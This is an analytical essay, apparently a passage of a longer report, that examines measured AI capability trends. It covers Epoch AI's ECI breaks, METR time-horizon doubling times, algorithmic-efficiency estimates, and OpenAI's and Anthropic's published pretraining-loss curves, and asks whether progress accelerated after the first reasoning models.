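None of these trends was chosen at random. AI Impacts deliberately looked for likely jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit on how common jumps are. Similarly, ImageNet and Go are famous largely because a program did unexpectedly well at them. A list of benchmarks made in 2010, before anyone knew the results, would probably include more that improved gradually or hardly at all.

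Each series also covers one narrow task, whereas the ECI combines many tests, so a jump in one of them should move the index less. Grace expected narrow, uneven trends to average out in this way, but found that steady progress in a new technology can cause a jump in a broad record when it overtakes the old technology. Aeroplanes, for example, gradually became faster and gained range, then broke the record for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin as soon as they could fly that far. Neural networks may have done something similar in image recognition, since they were already beating earlier methods on simpler images before 2012.

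### Less compute for the same result

Record performance reflects both better methods and more compute. To separate the two, researchers fix a level of performance and measure the training compute required to reach it each year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Part of the gain came from AlexNet having been trained for longer than necessary. If its training had stopped after 62 passes over the data, the improvement would have been 30-fold, with a halving time of about 18 months.

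Other tasks improved faster over shorter periods. OpenAI reports that the transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. This gain averages 3.9x a year, but the same gain over seven years with no other progress would average only 1.8x. An average over a few years depends heavily on whether the period includes a major advance, and it doesn't show whether progress came all at once.

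*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a longer trend from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, based on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. The compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3x a year.

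Their basic equation is

loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is time. A, B, α and β are constants that the fit estimates. Better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of data more useful, at the rates g and h. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for the same loss falls at the combined rate g + h. Both rates are constant, so the fitted trend is smooth by assumption, however unevenly progress really happened.

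Ho and colleagues also let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. Splitting the data in 2017 produced a pronounced speed-up, but splitting it in 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020 made much less difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration but warned that the test could miss smaller changes. The transformer appeared in 2017, which may explain the speed-up that year, but the earlier data are sparse.

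In a separate version of the model, the transformer's estimated contribution was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, with an interval from 3 to 46. The central estimate equals roughly a fifth of all the algorithmic gains on a log scale, or nearly two years of average progress.

### How one step can look like years of progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute far more of the gains to the transformer. They trained small language models and removed individual improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x compared with an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer.

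When the two designs were compared at different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The following breakdown extrapolates to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
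| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |

The total is about 3,360x. Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000x, although they observed no gain that large in their data.

The mathematics shows how a single invention can produce a smooth trend. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

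C^(b/a − 1)

If developers increase C by the same percentage every year, this factor also grows by a constant percentage, even if nobody improves the transformer after its invention.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives an example in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 compute levels than at 2018 levels. Attributing that increase to the passage of time would give an estimate of about 39% algorithmic progress a year, although the algorithm never changed.

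The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of modern transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of a standard transformer. Long-running gains over an old method are therefore weak evidence that current methods are still improving.

Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown is uncertain because their experiments were small. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected to an earlier version because it extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction,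 but this check can't rule out a different relationship at larger scales.

Ho and colleagues' data don't settle the matter, because equations in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as their preferred equation. Their method also counts better training data as algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues did not test data quality. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for much of the measured gain, partly because capability has recently kept rising without much growth in training compute. The transformer's advantage grows only if developers keep scaling up, so it can't easily explain that recent rise.

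## The change in capability trends since the first reasoning models

Three analyses that Epoch AI published between December 2025 and September 2026 all found that AI capability has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. Extrapolating the new pace has predicted later models' capability well so far. The old pace is much harder to estimate because the estimate depends heavily on a single model, GPT-4, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain too.

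### A break dated before the first reasoning model

In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one break to the 17 models that had set records on the ECI over the previous four years. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). The estimated speed-up was between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

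The method may partly explain the early date, because it required the two lines to meet. A jump in September 2024 could therefore show up as a change of slope some months earlier. For example, Epoch AI fitted separate lines in September 2026. If we extend the line for reasoning models backwards, it meets the line for other models in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

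One model's release date probably had a similar effect. The December data list Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The September 2026 data list two versions of the model separately, with a score of 127.2 for the May 2024 version and 132.7 for the September 2024 version. Pairing the later version's score with the earlier date makes the rise seem to start too early.

But progress in non-reasoning models did speed up in the spring of 2024. In the September 2026 data, the record for these models rose by only 0.3 points in about a year, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024). It rose by 11 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. At least some of the acceleration therefore happened without reasoning models, though developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning in models that did not write out their reasoning.

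The estimate of 8.3 points a year before the break is also shaky because it relies on a few models from 2021 and 2022 that were run on few of the tests. The record rose by about 10 points a year from Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, but by about 4 points a year if measured from GPT-3.5, which came out three months after Gopher. In its notice of the results, Epoch AI advised caution about scores from before 2023, although it found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions.

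### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether the acceleration also appeared in other measures. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted the eight curves described earlier to each measure and compared their forecasts over the next six months.

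On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest described the data most accurately. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line was a clearly worse fit from 2023 onwards.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of the data, because the choice of models can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. For example, if developers start releasing models more often, a list of record-setting models has more points in recent months even if progress is no faster. One version therefore used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in a value for every day between records. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

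The ranking of the curves was much less certain. Epoch AI tested it by removing one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, at a time and checking whether a different curve came first. Several accelerating curves came first often enough to count among the best. The data are therefore evidence that progress has sped up, but they can't show whether the pace increased once and then stayed steady or has kept increasing. Both possibilities fit the past data about equally well but lead to very different long extrapolations.

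The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from the others after seeing that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in 2024 with only o1-preview and o1-mini to go on could not have estimated the slope of the second line.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. If so, the acceleration depends on the kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a moderate change.

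### How much came from the jump and how much from the slope

In the simplest of the three analyses, from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 models that had set a record among reasoning models and another to the 10 that had set a record among non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.4.

When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The initial jump was about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the non-reasoning line, extended well past its last model, would have reached 143.7. The gap had grown to about 18 points, 13.5 of them due to the reasoning line's steeper slope.

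This makes the change look mostly like a slope change, with a smaller level shift at the start. But the result depends on GPT-4. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning line there because it considers GPT-4 the first truly frontier model in the standard dataset. GPT-4 was well ahead of its time, and the record barely rose for almost a year afterward, which flattens the line. Refitting the line to the other nine models gives a very different result.

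| | All ten non-reasoning models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of non-reasoning line (points per year) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Gap in September 2024 (points) | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Gap in June 2026 (points) | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Part of that gap due to slope (points) | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The jump stays almost the same, but the difference in slope shrinks by more than half. Reasoning models then improve about 1.3 times as fast as other models, instead of 2.2 times. GPT-4 has much the same effect here as AlphaGo Zero had in the compute record, where one system far above the trend made the following years look slow.

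The second column is not obviously better, because leaving out GPT-4 starts the line at the end of a slow year, which makes growth look faster. The old pace was somewhere between 6 and 11 points a year, depending on how much of the quiet period after GPT-4 we count as normal. A forecaster who thinks the pace could fall back to the old trend has to choose a rate within that range.

The jump is also uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the next record in September 2024 overlap. The range was 133 to 141 for reasoning models and 127 to 138 for other models, so one or two new models could not have shown that a separate trend had begun.

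The reasoning line is much more stable. None of its 13 models is more than 2.2 points from it, and leaving out the first, o1-mini, only lowers the slope from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year. Still, 13 models over 21 months is a small sample, and 10 of them came from OpenAI, so the line largely describes one company's progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons come from a single collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model can still succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2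 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the report also noted a possibly faster pace from 2024, doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points.

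The case for a faster pace grew stronger over the following year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In its December analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on METR's measure had sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The October date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than the ECI's April break does.

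In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks made recent progress look faster.

| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
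| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old results with new results for later models.)

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when it changed its tasks, although the models were mostly the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new tasks better but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 90-day figure is weak evidence on its own because it covers a short period and is sensitive to the choice of tasks.

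Later checks support METR's doubling times better than its time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole series up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

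Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem that affects the slope. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

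In the older data, the record rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 30 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, passing through most of this easy range. Some of that growth may have required little improvement in ability. Correcting for this would slow the earlier trend and make the acceleration after October 2024 larger.

The measure became much less informative in 2026 because the best models could do nearly all the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which already had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier.

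The interval for Opus 4.6, however, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, the seven-month doubling time predicts about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day doubling time predicts about 9. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher than both predictions, but both fall inside its interval, so it could not show which trend was right. Choices in the analysis also affected the estimates more as METR ran out of sufficiently difficult tasks. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, lowering some by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

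On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially. It puts the doubling time in the earlier data at four months, close to the 131 days that METR found for models since 2023.

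### Testing the new pace on later models

Newer models now provide a check on the December 2025 estimate. Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record when Epoch AI made the estimate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held it by June 2026. Over the 203 days between their releases, growth of 15.5 points a year would add 8.6 points, and the older rate of 8.3 points a year would add 4.6. The actual difference was 9.4 points in the September data. This is good evidence for the faster pace because none of the models released in 2026 had influenced the estimate.

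Epoch AI's September trend line gives a second, shorter test. It used data up to 1 September 2026, when the last model to set a record was Claude Fable 5. Extending the line gives a score of 165 to 166 for September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reported that Astra scored 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

By October the same model, GPT-6 Astra, had a score of 169, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The score changed because the index did, not because the model had improved. When Epoch AI refits the index, only the two anchor scores of 130 and 150 stay fixed, so the scores of models far above them can change. Those scores have risen repeatedly since June, when the news site ProPakistani reported the earliest figures in the table below.

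| Model | June 2026 | 1 September | After GPT-6 Astra's release | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 161.1 | 162 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 164 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 166 | 169 |

These changes are large enough to affect the measured trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by about 14.5 points a year based on Astra's first score, or about 17 based on its October score. Anyone who compares new scores with the September line is therefore likely to see an acceleration that comes partly from the refitting.

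This matters most for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, while the September line gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. If the trend had not changed, a new record would have had about a 5% chance of landing that high. But GPT-6 Astra had also set a record since the fit, and the chance that at least one of two records would land that high is nearly 10%. Subtracting the two or three points that other top models gained between September and October puts Fable 5.2 at 171 or 172, well inside the interval.

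Fable 5.2 is weak evidence of another acceleration, even when the alternative is a faster trend that fits it almost perfectly. If the pace had doubled in June 2026, the trend line would have reached about 174 by 9 November. If scores are normally distributed around either line, with the spread suggested by the upper half of Epoch AI's interval, a score of 174 is about four times as likely under the doubled pace as under the unchanged one. With the correction for refitting, it is less than twice as likely.

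Fable 5.2 scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, the largest step between records since o1 beat o1-mini by six points in December 2024. That earlier jump is another reason for caution, because growth slowed after it. The record rose by fewer than eight points over the next ten months, and the long-run line ended up passing close to the scores from both periods.

### A possible second acceleration at Anthropic

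The strongest evidence that progress has sped up again is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used data from inside the company, including Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Capability grew about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as before, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The interval is wide, at roughly 1.3x to 3x, and the comparison period began in March 2024, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is therefore a second doubling of the rate of progress, on top of the one in 2024.

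Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public scores show a similar but smaller change. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about 1.7 times as fast. Some of the speedup came from catching up, since Anthropic's best model was three points behind the record in September 2025 and held the record nine months later. Without those three points, the later pace would have been about 18 points a year.

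The overall record also rose by about 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, compared with 13 over the previous 13 months. But starting in October 2025 makes the acceleration look larger, because GPT-5 Pro, which set the record that month, was further below the fitted line on its release than any of the other 12 record-setters. The public data up to June are compatible with a modest second acceleration, but a single straight line fits them about as well as can be expected with 13 models. Anthropic's internal models may have been improving faster than the ones it released.

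### Beyond code and mathematics

The three measures that showed faster progress in Epoch AI's April study rely mostly on programming and mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, developers have deliberately worked on these areas, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Even within these areas, a single index hides large differences between subjects. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress on the reasoning line, so when AI reaches a given level depends noticeably on the subject.

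Models do much worse on open-ended work. For its November update, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

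These results show that models are still weak at such work, but not how quickly they are improving. Nobody gave the same tasks to the models of 2023 and early 2024, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Examples of fast progress outside code and mathematics have the same problem. Mantell and Stewart describe how, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty, but this record begins long after reasoning models arrived. Among these tests that are harder to train for, only WeirdML has results from both before and after the change, and they show no break.

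## What developers' own figures show about the cause of the change

An earlier break is a useful guide to the one in 2024 only if the two had similar causes. If developers moved spare compute into a new use, the extra growth should end when the spare compute runs out, as happened at the frontier around 2018 according to the overhang account. If methods improved in a lasting way, the extra growth could continue. Benchmark scores can't separate these causes because they measure only the finished model's performance. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures for the first stage of training alone, so outsiders can now estimate what the later stages added.

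### Two curves of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and to use it in setting safety limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by releasing the Claude models' losses and arguing against relying on such figures.

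Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how loss is calculated. Researchers give the model a text and look up the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, since e^(−0.91) is 0.40. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

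Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this doesn't mean it predicted text better. Each company tests its models on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026) and, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), reports loss in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026, well after the first reasoning models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one break to the 13 published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November, whose loss is lower still, at 0.732.

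The loss of OpenAI's models changed little before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The flat stretch may be partly due to OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually gives fewer and longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so the loss can rise even when the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its curve shows too little improvement in the spring of 2024. Mowshowitz reports this worry, along with Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's whole shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz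 doubts Ord's suspicion, but OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

Anthropic's loss curve doesn't bend in 2024 either. Loss was 0.279 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, but its figures support this less clearly for released models than for unreleased ones.

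| Models compared | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, if dated to September 2026 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.031 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, if dated to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Mythos Preview to the best internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

How fast the figure fell across released models depends on the date used for Fable 5.2. 凤凰网 dates it to September, which makes the fall about 50% faster than before. Using its public release on 9 November makes the fall only slightly faster. The last row looks twice as fast partly because it compares a model on its release date with one that Anthropic hasn't released yet. The earlier models also existed for some time before their release, so adding unreleased models to the end of the series exaggerates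 recent progress. The three internal models improved quickly, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three models are very little data.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan set the losses beside the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Several models with almost identical losses have very different scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own measure) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
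| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though it was better at predicting text by more than OpenAI's curve used to fall in a year. Most of the gain in OpenAI's first reasoning models must therefore have come from something developers did after pretraining.

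These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the obvious candidate for the cause. One confound is the computation used to answer. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so their scores reflect both what they learned in training and the extra computation on each question. The loss doesn't measure that extra computation. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

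Besides reinforcement learning, post-training includes fine-tuning models on worked examples and training them to imitate stronger ones. An equal loss also does not prove that two models share the same base, though Epoch AI considers it likely that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Kaplan chose these models to argue that a limit on loss would miss important gains, so they are probably among the clearest cases of such gains.

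Pretraining still appears to have mattered. In the table, GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and its lower loss is the most likely reason.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner test of reinforcement learning because the base model stays the same throughout. According to Epoch AI, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training, so even here the effects of training and of longer reasoning are hard to separate.

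Anyone can download the weights of open models and measure their loss, which allows a broader estimate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the ECI scores of open reasoning models with the same base-model loss rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data. By this estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open models came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to closed models. Open developers can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which may raise post-training's share of progress.

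### What a record of training compute would miss

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. With high reasoning effort, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI argues that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed GPT-4o's scores very little.

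When frontier compute grows four- or fivefold a year, an extra 10% is less than a month's growth. It is also far smaller than the threefold error in even the best estimates of a model's compute, so an analyst who followed only training compute in 2024 would have seen no break.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less. Some of the models under that threshold advanced the frontier, which suggests that compute has since become an even poorer guide to capability. Public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

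The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who cites a later clarification by Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but in a reply to backslashN's post he halved the amount of hardware he had assumed. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, set Anthropic's recent records and may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

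An upper limit on compute isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, either. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶ FLOP, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. A 2026 model could have used several times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still have stayed under the same limit.

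Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from compute used outside the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. Counting only the operations in the final run leaves out both uses. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, where generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case, but it shows how a developer can get a better model from a final run of the same size.

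### Efficiency gains since 2023

If better methods caused the break, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability should have begun to fall faster. Ho and colleagues, who judged models by how well they predicted text, found that it fell nearly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 to 2025, one calculation that includes post-training gives a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold.

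The calculation combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives an efficiency gain of 16x a year, and a weighted average gives 57x.

Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the median is still 16x and the average falls to 44x. A critic had objected that these two inefficient models were behind the result. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The critic withdrew the claim.

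A more serious problem is that the estimated gain is about 2x a year at one score and about 30,000x a year at another. Each trend line is based on at most eight models, and some on only two. The method also measures how quickly developers can reproduce a known result with fewer resources, which they can do partly by copying the outputs of the first model to achieve it. Developers advancing the frontier have no such model to copy. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

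The difference between 3x and 16x is poor evidence of an acceleration because the two figures measure different things and nobody has applied the newer method to the years before 2023. Even taken at face value, the newer estimate is barely large enough to explain the break. In the equation Ho and colleagues use to link compute and capability, doubling the pace of capability growth without faster growth in compute would require efficiency gains of roughly 50x to 130x a year. The range reflects different assumptions about how much capability improves when compute is multiplied by a given factor.

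### Whether reinforcement learning was catching up

The small share of compute behind o1 suggests that reinforcement learning could grow extremely fast at first because it used so little compute compared with the rest of training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew 4x to 5x a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Starting at a hundredth, it would take between seven months and a little over a year. After that, developers could sustain that growth only by enlarging the whole training run just as fast, which no one could afford for long.

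On this account, the fast progress after 2024 should be temporary. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, applies this argument to METR's time-horizon measure. It suggests that reinforcement learning had almost reached the scale of pretraining with Grok 4, and possibly with GPT-5. If the boost ended there, it would have moved the old trend forward by less than a year, as a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in slope. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of compute spending.

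No developer has published enough to plot the compute used for reinforcement learning through 2026, but Anthropic's ceiling on training compute allows a rough check. A developer that used only 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning in September 2024, and increased that tenfold every five months, would have been using 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2025. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for their entire training. Unless Anthropic started much later or from a much lower level, growth in its reinforcement-learning compute must have slowed a great deal for those models.

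Capability did not slow when growth in reinforcement learning did. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score kept rising by about 14 points a year up to September 2026. Gains from post-training also seem to have continued, since the AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6 between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, while the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. The simplest form of the catch-up hypothesis, in which capability slows as soon as growth in reinforcement learning slows, has therefore not held so far.

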